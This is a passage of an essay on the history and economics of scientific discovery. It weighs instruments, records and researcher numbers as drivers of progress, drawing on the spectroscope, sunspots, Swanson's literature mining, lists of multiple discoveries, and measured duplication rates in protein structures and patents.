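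Sunspots are occasionally large enough to see without a telescope, and Chinese astronomers had recorded them for more than 1,500 years before the telescope was invented. Europeans rarely looked for them. In 1607, Johannes Kepler projected an image of the Sun through a small hole, noticed a dark spot and mistakenly announced that he had seen Mercury passing in front of the Sun. The telescope made much smaller spots visible, so an observer could expect to see some on most days. Someone who looked daily would notice that the spots all crossed the disc in the same direction in about two weeks.

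The obvious explanations left were small bodies circling close to the Sun or marks on a rotating Sun. Fabricius chose rotation, while Scheiner preferred small planets, which would have kept the Sun unblemished. Galileo pointed out that the spots grow narrower near the edge of the disc, as marks on a globe would.

Europe did not have many more astronomers in 1611 than in 1600. Very few of them owned a good telescope, but those who pointed one at the Sun found spots almost at once. Adding a hundred astronomers without telescopes would not have helped, and giving them telescopes would mostly have produced more claims to the same discovery. More researchers may have helped explain the spots, since the observers disagreed about what they were and reached an answer by arguing. So λ was close to zero for the discovery that the Sun has spots, but it may well have been higher for the explanation.

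The telescope was itself a multiple, which complicates the case that instruments set the pace. Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker in Middelburg, applied for a patent on it in October 1608, and within weeks two other Dutchmen claimed to know how to make one. Suitable convex and concave lenses had been on sale for about 150 years. The historian of optics Rolf Willach argues that the lenses were too irregular near the edges to give a sharp image, and that the real invention was to cover all but the centre. On his account, the missing part was a card with a hole in it, which anyone could have made since the fifteenth century.

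### New elements, 1860–1875

Chemists found no new elements for 16 years after ruthenium in 1844. They then found four in four years, starting with caesium in 1860, because of a method that Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff developed at Heidelberg. Bunsen and Kirchhoff heated a sample in a gas flame and passed the light through a slit and a prism. Each element produced bright lines at its own fixed positions, so a line that matched no known element meant an unknown one. Chemists previously had to separate out enough of a substance to show that it behaved differently from everything else, but with the spectroscope they could detect a new element from a trace too small to weigh.

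| Element | Year | Discoverers | Colour of the lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 1860 | Bunsen and Kirchhoff | blue | mineral water |
| Rubidium | 1861 | Bunsen and Kirchhoff | red | lepidolite, a kind of mica |
| Thallium | 1861 and 1862 | Crookes; Lamy | green | residues from sulphuric acid works |
| Indium | 1863 | Reich and Richter | indigo | zinc ore |
| Gallium | 1875 | Lecoq de Boisbaudran | violet | zinc ore |

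In about 1850, the English chemist William Crookes received a residue containing selenium. He extracted the selenium and kept some of the remaining material, expecting it to contain tellurium. In March 1861 he looked at it through a spectroscope and saw a bright green line that belonged to neither element. This resembles a controlled comparison, because Crookes had owned the material for about ten years and the main thing that had changed was the instrument.

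Claude-Auguste Lamy saw the green line in Lille in 1862, in a deposit from a different acid works, and produced an ingot of the metal. He and Crookes both exhibited thallium in London that year and argued over who deserved the credit. Crookes had announced his line in print a year earlier, so there is some doubt that Lamy discovered it independently. Ferdinand Reich, at the mining school in Freiberg, was looking for thallium in local ores when he found indium instead. Reich was colour-blind, so his assistant, Theodor Richter, looked through the spectroscope for him.

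Here too, the discoverers' equipment mattered more than their numbers. German universities trained growing numbers of chemists from 1844 to 1860, but none of those chemists found an element during that time. In the early 1860s, six people found four elements.

But the years after 1863 give less support to the case for instruments. The number of chemists kept growing and spectroscopes were cheap, yet nobody isolated another new element until 1875. (Astronomers did see the first sign of helium, an unexplained yellow line in sunlight, in 1868.) We would expect a burst followed by a lull if each instrument opens up a limited stock of discoveries, but a high β would produce the same pattern once the easy elements had been found, however many instruments there were. Labour also mattered, as Bunsen had to boil down some 40 tonnes of mineral water to collect a few grams of caesium salts.

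The spectroscope was also partly an idea. Prisms were ancient, and in the 1820s the English scientist William Henry Fox Talbot had suggested identifying substances from the spectra of their flames. Bunsen and Kirchhoff added a nearly colourless gas flame, so that the burner's light did not obscure the sample's. They also showed convincingly that the spectral lines belonged to the elements themselves. Journals could spread that finding much faster than workshops could make prisms.

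### The cost of finding what is already known

*How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* credits the rapid progress of the 17th century to telescopes, microscopes and scientific journals, which first appeared in the 1660s. The economic historian Joel Mokyr developed the argument for records in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He defines a society's useful knowledge as everything that any of its members knows or has stored. How much good it does depends on the *access cost*, meaning how hard it is for someone who needs a piece of knowledge to discover that it exists, get hold of it and decide whether to trust it. By Mokyr's definition, Henry Cavendish's unpublished results were part of British knowledge in 1800, but nobody else could have used them.

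Mokyr thinks that knowledge became much easier to get in eighteenth-century Europe. Encyclopedias appeared with engraved plates of machinery, scientific societies published their proceedings, lecturers toured provincial towns, and units and notation became more standardized. He thinks this is a large part of why the Industrial Revolution did not fizzle out as earlier bursts of invention had. In his account, it also matters whether people know *why* a technique works, because without that knowledge they have to improve it by trial and error. The French confectioner Nicolas Appert was preserving food in sealed, heated jars by the early 1800s without knowing about microbes, and nobody worked out reliable heating times until the 1890s.

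In the ideas production function, easier access would raise the rate of progress even with no change in S and no new discovery in A. The historical evidence can't isolate that effect, because the countries that printed encyclopedias were also getting richer, more literate and more populous. By Kremer's argument, we would expect them to invent faster anyway. Clearer evidence comes from archives and collections that suddenly opened to new users.

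### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, a physicist who became a professor of library science at the University of Chicago, went further than Mokyr and argued that published research contains discoveries that nobody has yet made. FreakTakes, a blog on the history of research, recounts his 1986 paper *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. If one article reports that A causes B, and another, by people unaware of the first, reports that B causes C, together they imply that A may cause C. But nobody knows this until somebody reads both.

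Swanson's first real example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm in the cold. One set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another set suggested that such changes might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson could find no paper that connected fish oil with the disease, so he proposed that someone test whether it helped. A clinical trial a few years later found that patients who took fish oil tolerated cold better and that their blood vessels took longer to go into spasm. The benefit appeared only in patients with the primary form of the condition, which isn't caused by another disease.

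His next case, on migraine and magnesium, better shows the work involved. He began with 2,500 article titles that contained the word "migraine". One mentioned *spreading depression*, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain, and papers on that subject reported that magnesium can stop it. He also guessed that migraine might involve blood vessel spasms, perhaps caused by some deficiency. Several hundred titles mentioned such spasms, but only four of those articles were indexed under "deficiency", and three of the four were about magnesium. Swanson eventually found eleven such links, and doctors now commonly give magnesium to migraine patients.

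Two good guesses do not show how often the method succeeds. It produced many other candidates, and Swanson discarded most of them, usually because the literature already mentioned the two terms together. Nobody tested enough of the rest to show how often a plausible chain from A to C is wrong.

The cases also offer some evidence that the number of researchers matters. Swanson needed a searchable index of medical articles, which earlier generations did not have. But once the index existed, the limit was the number of people willing to read across two specialisms. If there are thousands of unnoticed connections, thousands of extra readers could each look for a different one with little duplication. So a large backlog in the records is, if anything, a reason to expect a high λ.

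### The burden of knowledge

Records also create work, because somebody has to learn what is in them. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study longer to reach the frontier or else settle for a narrower part of it. People with narrower expertise then need larger teams to solve the same problem. If Jones is right, each person contributes less over a career, even if people are no less able and nature is no harder to understand.

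In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones looked for these effects in American patents. Each decade, the average age at which inventors got their first patent rose by more than half a year, the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17 per cent, and the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), a study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, he estimated that the age at which they became active in research rose from about 23 to about 31 over the twentieth century. Someone who retires at 65 would lose nearly a fifth of their working years to this later start, and Jones found no sign that greater productivity later in life made up for it.

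Longer training could have other causes, such as universities requiring more years of study because jobs are scarce, or funders favouring established applicants. Teams could also be growing because email makes collaboration easier or because scientists have become more generous with credit. The three trends together fit the burden of knowledge better than any one of those explanations, but they don't prove it.

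Jones's argument changes what better records should mean. A larger archive raises the burden, while a better textbook or search engine lowers it, so Mokyr's access cost matters more than the sheer amount of documentation. Specialisation may hold back instruments too. Eight of the ten leading toolmakers in Krauss's sample had degrees in more than one field, compared with 54 per cent of other Nobel discoverers. (All ten did the work between 1912 and 1985, and ten is a small number.)

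### Researchers make the instruments

An economist who favours researcher numbers can accept nearly all of this and still object that people invent the instruments, compile the indexes and write the textbooks. On this view, a larger research community should produce more of them, so headcount still sets the pace, but less directly.

A lack of staff or money evidently did not delay the invention of the ten tools Krauss examined. On average, 1.2 people made each tool, and six cost less than $1,000 in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. Half of the toolmakers were not professors, and three published their tool as part of a doctoral thesis.

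But small teams can still come from a large pool of researchers. Kremer's argument about population applies to toolmakers too, so ten times as many researchers should produce ten times as many new tools, even if only one or two people make each of them.

A stronger reply is that many instruments came from outside the field that used them. Astronomers got the telescope from spectacle-makers, and Kellermann notes that many of radio astronomy's important discoveries came out of military or communications research. Doubling the number of astronomers in 1600 would have done little to hasten the telescope's invention. This argument works for a single field but is less persuasive for the world as a whole, because a worldwide count of researchers would include spectacle-makers and radar engineers.

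The objection therefore stands, but it changes the meaning of λ. Let K be the stock of instruments, and let κ (kappa) be the percentage rise in the rate of progress from one per cent more of them:

**growth of A = a · S^λ · K^κ · A^(−β)**

If λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.6 (both invented), a tenfold overnight rise in the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.6 at first, because the newcomers have to share the old equipment. If they eventually build ten times as many instruments, the rate is 6.3 times what it would otherwise be at the same level of knowledge. An economist would therefore estimate λ at 0.2 after a year, but at 0.8 after the instruments were built.

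Both would be right, and the practical question is how long K takes to catch up. Craftsmen across Europe were copying the telescope within months, but the detectors that found gravitational waves in 2015 took decades and an enormous budget. *Big and Small* (2010) plots ten Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy against the scale of the instrument or group behind them and finds that large facilities have become more important over time. The measure of scale is subjective, by the paper's own account, and ten discoveries is again a small sample. If the trend is real, the wait for instruments has been getting longer, at least in astronomy. In AI research, K would be mostly compute.

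### Discoveries without new instruments

Some major advances needed no new apparatus. Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 without doing an experiment, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection without special equipment. Seven of Dyson's roughly 27 revolutions were of this kind. One objection is that such advances should have been impossible, or at least much rarer, if instruments governed the speed of science.

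Krauss answers that theorists use mathematical methods, which he counts as tools. But this defines tools so broadly that very little could contradict the claim. A better answer is that theorists depend on what instruments have already added to the records. Einstein's other famous 1905 paper, on light, drew on Philipp Lenard's recent measurements of electrons knocked out of metal. Darwin relied on specimens, other naturalists' reports and breeders' experience, and both he and Wallace said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had given them the key step.

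That answer works well for Einstein's paper on light, because the gap was only about three years, but less well for natural selection. Malthus first published his essay in 1798, forty years before Darwin read it in 1838, and Wallace had his idea in 1858. Evidence about species accumulated throughout that time, and part of the delay may have been a wait for more of it. But many naturalists had access to Malthus and to much the same evidence, and hardly any of them combined the two.

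## The historical lists of simultaneous discoveries and the argument from them

The best-known list of duplicate discoveries has 148 entries, including Darwin and Wallace's theory of natural selection (number 131). The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the list in 1922 in the article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They thought many inventions were inevitable. Many other people had noticed the pattern. Merton names about twenty of them, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, and treats the idea itself as an example of multiple discovery.

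Ogburn and Thomas explained inventions by the mental ability of inventors and the existing stock of culture, by which they mostly meant tools, materials and knowledge. Ogburn, who set out the reasoning in a book the same year, gave more weight to the stock. He agreed that inventors are more able than most people, but argued that every large population includes some very able people, and that the distribution of inborn ability could easily have stayed the same over centuries in which the stock grew enormously. Ability also cannot make up for a missing part. However much people wanted to fly, they could not build a practical aeroplane until they had an engine with more power for its weight than a steam engine. Ogburn used the list as evidence that the stock can determine particular inventions.

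Ogburn also compared the growth of the stock of inventions to compound interest, because more existing inventions give people more to invent with. He offered this only as a comparison, but taken literally, it leaves the number of inventors out of the formula, which would make λ and β both zero.

This reasoning does not account for the number of able people. Even if average ability has not changed, a rise in that number could explain why inventions became more frequent, as in Kremer's argument about population.

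Merton made a stronger claim in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, for which he and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that singletons are the cases that need explaining. He still thought genius mattered, because a great scientist makes discoveries that would otherwise take a larger number of lesser scientists. His best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 multiples, with 30 other scientists as his co-discoverers. Merton's account is therefore hard to use in support of the view that researcher numbers don't matter, since he believed that enough ordinary scientists could replace Kelvin.

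*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) applies the argument to technology. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, challenges the theory behind patents, which the law supposedly reserves for ideas that others in the field would not have had. He thinks two or more teams arrive at almost every significant invention at about the same time. A new demand attracts many inventors at once, and a cheaper component (his example is batteries) makes the same products possible for all of them. Most inventions are also small steps, each likely to come soon after the one before.

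Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives the usual moral of such lists: once an idea is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have it at the same time. To get from there to a conclusion about the speed of science takes five steps:

1. Different people have often made the same discovery.
2. They made it independently of each other.
3. The recorded cases are typical. Most other discoveries would also have had a second discoverer if news of the first had not stopped the search.
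4. A discovery with a second discoverer would have come at nearly the same time if the first had never lived.
5. The discoverers had the state of tools and knowledge in common, so that is what sets the date, and extra researchers would only have lengthened the list.

### Whether the discoveries were the same

Ogburn and Thomas knew that a weak point of their list was whether the discoveries grouped together were really the same. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things, but they kept the nebular hypothesis of how the solar system formed, although Laplace's version was more detailed than Kant's. Some entries are wrong. The list has five people solving the problem of respiration in 1777, including Humphry Davy, who was born in December 1778.

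The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that the list confuses kinds of invention with particular inventions. For the steamboat, for example, Ogburn and Thomas name five claimants, and Lemley cites a historian who names eight. But John Fitch's first boat used mechanical oars, James Rumsey's used a jet of water from the stern, and Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. They shared the idea of putting a steam engine in a boat, which is easy to think of once both exist, and a label that broad covers more inventors than a label for one particular design would.

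Lemley's critics make a similar complaint. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a patent blog post, objects that he treats simultaneous inventors as interchangeable even though their inventions differed. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), accuse him of factual errors about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. In Lemley's view, Edison found a better filament for a lamp that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already developed. Several people had invented the light bulb if that means a strip of carbon glowing in a glass bulb, but far fewer had if it means a lamp with a thin, high-resistance filament, which would let one generator supply a whole district without thick, prohibitively expensive copper wires.

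Thomas Kuhn's 1959 paper on the conservation of energy is the most careful study of a single case. Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced the principle between 1842 and 1847, and Kuhn added eight others who had grasped important parts of it. He compared what the twelve had written and found that hardly any two of them meant the same thing. Mayer was a ship's doctor who had noticed that sailors' venous blood was unusually red in the tropics. Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, Marc Séguin was thinking about steam engines, and Michael Faraday was studying how electricity, magnetism and chemical action turn into one another. Physicists came to read all this as one discovery only later. Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* treats the discovery of oxygen in much the same way. At least three people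 had a claim to it, and they disagreed about what the gas was.

If Kuhn is right, the case against adding researchers is weaker. When twelve people all find the same thing, eleven of them are unnecessary, but if they each find different parts of a theory, they have divided the labour, and losing half of them might have delayed the theory.

Kuhn attributed the timing to three things that many of the pioneers shared: recently discovered ways of converting one kind of force into another, a practical interest in engines, and a German philosophical belief that nature is a unity. Only the first is clearly a matter of tools and knowledge. *Kuhn Revisited*, the abstract of a talk at a history of science conference in July 2026, extends Kuhn's list from twelve pioneers to twenty and gives an appreciably different set of factors, some of them individual. Kuhn's explanation is therefore not very secure,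 because it depends on which pioneers are included.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, try to avoid such judgements by using citations. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that score well on the disruption measure and found the most-cited work in each paper's reference list. If two papers displace the same work, as light bulbs displaced candles, they treat the papers as versions of the same breakthrough. The method is quick, but it has Schmookler's problem again, because different inventions can displace the same thing, as gas lamps and light bulbs both displaced candles.

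### Whether the discoverers were independent

Li and colleagues include the structure of DNA among their examples, describing Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. But Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs, Crick had read a report containing Franklin's measurements, and the two pairs published in the same issue of *Nature* by arrangement. Watson and Crick might not have found the structure that spring without Franklin's data, so the case can't show that the discovery would have come just as soon without her.

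More often, the discoverers had not seen each other's work but had learned from the same people. In 1874, Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel separately proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, a philosopher of science has used the case to argue that a discovery becomes an irresistible inference once enough data have accumulated. But both men had recently worked in Adolphe Wurtz's laboratory in Paris. Shared data could explain the coincidence, but so could a shared teacher or the same conversations.

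Brooke contrasts the view that data make discoveries irresistible with the view that economic conditions are responsible. Darwin and Wallace came from the same country, where industrial competition was everywhere, and evolution had been a popular topic there since the anonymous bestseller *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* appeared in 1844. Schmookler also explained technology by economics, since he thought inventors go where the demand is. If a common demand leads inventors to the same problem, duplicate inventions reflect what people wanted at the time, and the tools needed to make them may have been available for decades.

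### What a list of successes can show

Ogburn and Thomas searched histories of science and technology for duplicate discoveries and found 148. Lemley cites them for the finding that inventors only rarely come up with something that nobody else was developing, but they didn't find this, because they didn't count the discoveries that had no duplicate. Ogburn granted that someone could compile an impressive list of inventions made only once, and he thought the wheel was probably one of them. But he didn't think such a list would matter much, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again.

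A longer list has the same defect. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 multiples, which according to Li and colleagues took a decade of searching by hand, but working out how common multiples are also requires the total number of discoveries. Lemley reports that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But a patent reaches court only if its owner thinks someone else is using the invention. Inventions that nobody else came up with, or that nobody else wanted, don't produce lawsuits, so the percentage is little help in estimating how common they are.

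Merton saw that counting recorded multiples would not prove his claim about singletons, so he looked for signs of duplicate discoveries that had never been published. Some scientists wrote that they had dropped a line of work when a rival published. Some continued and reported their results as independent confirmation. Others learned of an earlier discoverer only when that person's unpublished papers came to light or when someone spoke up after a lecture. Merton also pointed to the precautions scientists take to protect their priority, which suggest that they expect others to make the same discovery. Academies used to accept sealed and dated notes, so that an author could later prove priority without giving the idea away. Lavoisier deposited one on combustion in 1772.

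Priority disputes are part of the same evidence, and Merton suspected that scientists and their biographers play them down. His rule of thumb was that if a biography describes its subject as indifferent to priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. Harvey Cushing describes the surgeon William Halsted this way, and about twenty pages later Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

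This evidence shows that recorded multiples are an undercount, but not that nearly every discovery would have been duplicated. Fear of being forestalled is strongest where many people are pursuing an obvious prize, so it is a poor guide to how often discoveries are duplicated in unfashionable fields. Someone who abandons a project might never have finished it, and both parties to a priority dispute have reasons to exaggerate how alike their discoveries were. Merton comes closest to having a denominator in the case of Kelvin, where the 32 multiples came from about 400 papers and addresses, or roughly one for every twelve. The number of papers isn't the number of discoveries, and Kelvin can't have heard about every duplicate, but one in twelve is far from "all". Later researchers have measured rates of duplication directly, by starting from a defined set of projects rather than from known duplicates.

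*Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that, according to critics, the theory doesn't explain discoveries made only once, or account for the education and passion that particular people bring to their work. Merton does explain single discoveries as forestalled multiples, which others would have made if someone hadn't announced them first. But one can say this about any single discovery, so no historical list could count against his explanation.

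### Soon or eventually

Calling the telephone "inevitable" could mean that if Bell and Gray had both died in 1875, somebody else would have invented it by about 1877, or only that somebody would have invented it eventually. The fourth step of the argument depends on the first claim, but many of the listed cases support only the second.

In about 55 of the 148 entries in the 1922 list, the discoverers were within a year or so of one another. In about 40, the first and last dates are ten or more years apart. The list includes the principle of hydrostatics as a duplicate discovery by Archimedes and the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart. Merton reported that about 20 per cent of his multiples fell within a year and 34 per cent took ten years or more. Even if we accept every case, then, a large minority are evidence that a discovery can be made again a decade or much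 longer after the first time.

In 1963, Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are "poorly identified" because historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. If ten people tried and two succeeded, then with only five trying, nobody might have succeeded for years. He warned that funding only one team per problem, to avoid duplication, could make a discovery far from inevitable within a given period. Li and colleagues also call breakthroughs inevitable, but add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect "how and when" they happen, and the speed of science depends on when they happen.

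### Mendel in 1866 and 1900

In the 1922 list, Gregor Mendel shares an entry with three botanists who published 34 years after him. Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno in the Czech Republic), crossed tall pea plants with short ones and got only tall offspring. When he bred from these, about a quarter of the next generation were short. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for height and passes one on at random, and that the factor for tallness masks the factor for shortness. His paper came out in 1866 in the journal of the local natural history society, which went to more than a hundred libraries, but hardly anyone noticed it.

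In the spring of 1900, Hugo de Vries in Amsterdam, Carl Correns in Tübingen and Erich von Tschermak in Vienna published similar results within about three months. Each mentioned Mendel and presented his own work as independent, but historians have doubts about that. Correns's notes show that he had read Mendel's paper in 1896, and historians have long argued over when de Vries first saw it.

The entry therefore combines two events with different causes. The first is the rediscovery in 1900 of Mendel's 1866 paper. Rediscoveries happen when records fail, and in this case biologists either didn't come across the paper or didn't see why it mattered. Merton describes this as a signal lost in the noise, which somebody has to send again. The second event is a simultaneous multiple, the three papers published in 1900. By then, microscopists had described chromosomes and how they divide, and several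 botanists were looking for discrete units of inheritance and growing hybrids to find them.

Lack of equipment can't explain the delay, because another botanist could have found Mendel's ratios with only a garden, a paintbrush for moving pollen, several years and a willingness to count peas. Better microscopes may have helped indirectly, by giving people a reason to care about the answer. More researchers might also have helped. If three botanists had published the ratios in 1866, the ratios would have been harder to overlook, and Merton argues that duplicate discoveries are useful for this reason. On that view, some researchers who duplicate a discovery speed up science even though they add nothing new to A.

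### What a count of multiples reveals about records and researchers

When records are good, many people know the latest results and are likely to take the same next step at the same time. Bad records leave people unaware of what others have already done, so they do it again years later. Both raise the number of multiples, so we can't tell from a total that combines them, such as 148 or 264, whether a field's records were good or bad.

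Separating the two kinds helps, but not as much as one might hope, because the speed of news matters as well. If researchers hear of a discovery within days, most of their rivals will stop before finishing. If they hear after a year, several will have finished. These are the effects one would expect from each change on its own:

| Change in a field | Multiples close together | Rediscoveries long after |
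|---|---|---|
| More people work on each problem | more | sooner, if the first discovery was lost |
| A new instrument reaches everyone at once | more | little change |
| Older work becomes easier to find | more, as more people start from the same point | fewer |
| New results circulate faster | fewer, as rivals stop early | fewer |

The first two rows show the main difficulty with the fifth step. Take two invented fields in which news of a discovery needs six months to spread. In one, 100 people are working on a problem with poor tools, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of solving it in any given month. In the other, 20 people have better tools, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance. In both fields the first solution takes about two months on average, and we would expect about three more people to find it before the news arrives. A historian who knew only the dates and the names of the discoverers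 could not tell the fields apart. We would expect four people to make the same discovery at about the same time if a field had many researchers, very good tools, or a moderate amount of each.

Historians could in principle decide between the two explanations by counting everyone who was searching, including those who found nothing. The compilers of the lists could not do this, because people who fail to make a discovery rarely appear in histories of it.

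Even the argument that records produce simultaneous discoveries depends partly on the number of people. Lemley borrows Joel Mokyr's idea that simultaneous inventions became more common as access to knowledge spread. When a few people guarded what was known, only they could invent anything, so inventions were rare and duplicates even rarer. Easier access let far more people try. If this is right, better records worked largely by increasing the number of possible inventors, and a rise in simultaneous inventions would be evidence for both explanations.

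## How often the same discovery is made more than once

Since the 1960s, several researchers have tried to measure how common multiples are, and their estimates range from about 1 in 5,000 to more than half. Clancy, who collected most of the figures for papers and patents, thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible for ordinary scientific work.

### Asking scientists

In spring 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether they had ever been "anticipated", then the usual word for being scooped. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said it had happened at least once.

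When Hagstrom asked scientists about their current work, only 1.2 per cent said that someone had already anticipated it. Clancy assumes that people are on average halfway through a project, and so doubles the figure to get about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. This is roughly consistent with the career-long figure, because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of being anticipated, has a 64 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once.

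Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, so they may have included rivals who had only done something similar, which would make 1.2 per cent too high. But people who had given up a project after being scooped would no longer have called it current, and some of the others had rivals they hadn't heard about yet. Both of these omissions make the figure too low.

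### Protein structures

The best data come from structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, biologists usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the X-rays scatter. This process can take years. Once one team has published a structure, a second team that solves the same protein mostly confirms the result, so it is unusually clear in this field what counts as the same discovery.

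The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Since the early 1990s, most journals have published a structure only if its authors deposit it in the archive (Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). The archive keeps each deposit secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears. It is therefore close to a census of finished structures, including those that never led to a paper, which a search of journals would miss.

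Hill and Stein count two projects as a race if the proteins' amino-acid sequences are at least 50 per cent alike and both teams deposited their structures before either structure became public. The losing team therefore could not have copied the winner's structure from the archive.

One example is the structure of the enzyme cytochrome P450cam joined to the protein it works with. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, one week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out that June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's came out in August with a paper in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. While its paper was still under review, the Leiden team learned that Irvine had found an essentially identical arrangement.

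Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent. About half of the projects in a race lost it, so Hill and Stein put a team's chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 3 per cent. Clancy, who used Hill and Stein's 2020 draft, reports that 2.9 per cent of proteins were independently discovered more than once. Only 5.6 per cent of the races involved more than two teams.

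These rates leave out teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Where Hill and Stein had the dates to check, they found 1,778 of these earlier scoops, compared with 979 that happened after the team had deposited its structure. If the same proportion holds for the whole archive, a team's chance of being scooped after collecting its data is 7 or 8 per cent rather than 3. This estimate still excludes teams that gave up and never deposited anything.

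The choice of denominator also lowers the rate. Many of the 67,297 projects were about close relatives of a protein whose shape biologists already knew, so they had no chance of being first. The archive contains about 30,000 groups of similar proteins, or about 19 for every race. Counting by group therefore gives a rate of roughly 5 per cent, compared with 2.4 races per hundred projects. (This is approximate, because the number of groups isn't limited to the same years.)

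Work on protein structures may not be typical of science, since each structure has one right answer. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several papers on the minimum wage may appear at about the same time but study different places with different methods. The first doesn't make the others redundant, and it would be hard to say whether they are one discovery or several.

Structural biologists expect far more duplication than there is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, and on average they guessed a 27 per cent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, nine times the actual figure. In this field, at least, scientists' fears are a poor guide to how often discoveries are duplicated, although Merton had treated scientists' precautions against being forestalled as a sign that duplication is common.

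### New words and shared citations

In 2020, Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that had not been in use from 1991 to 2006. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

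Clancy thinks this is too high, because the same author may have used a new term in two papers, and suggests that 2 to 3 per cent is more likely. Two papers in the same year may not be independent either, since someone who reads a paper in January can use its vocabulary by December. But the method misses people who had the same idea and described it in different words.

Scientists often cite two papers side by side in the same brackets when they regard them as reporting the same discovery. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, wrote a program to find such pairs among biomedical papers and published a list of 10,927. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* describes four measures of how alike the papers in each pair are, including the similarity of their wording and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users of the list can decide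 how alike two papers must be to count as the same discovery.

The list is good for studying what happens to twin papers, but it doesn't give a rate. PubMed, the database Bikard used, had 29.3 million papers, so there was one pair for every 2,700 papers. But most papers could never have qualified. Clancy explains that each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and that at least three of the papers citing both must be available in full. Clancy couldn't tell how many papers were eligible. If a tenth were, there would be 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers, and if only a hundredth were, there would be 3.7.

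Bikard's method also misses a pair if everyone cites the winner and ignores the loser. Hill and Stein's data suggest that this is not a severe problem for teams that had already finished. About 85 per cent of the scooped projects still led to a published paper. Losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning ones, or 44 per cent of the pair's total.

### Patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever invented something first, even if somebody else had applied first. If two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy assumes that every one was a real case of independent invention and divides the total by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years,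 which gives a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

This rate surely understates how often inventions in general are duplicated, because it counts only cases where the patent office noticed the overlap and the dispute lasted until a decision. It also omits inventors who heard about a rival and never applied.

Clancy's other estimate is that later inventors may reinvent up to 8 per cent of patented inventions over the following decade. This is an upper bound on the share of patents that examiners cited to block a later application, which the applicant then abandoned. Some of those applicants may have known about the earlier patent and failed to make their own version different enough. The two rates, both based on records from the same patent office, differ by a factor of 400, partly because a decade leaves far more time for reinvention.

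Some of this overlap came from secrecy. Until 2000, the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. It then began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, and Lück and colleagues found that this reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Some of the remaining overlap may have come from inventors who missed what was already public, and some from inventors who applied before the 18 months were up.

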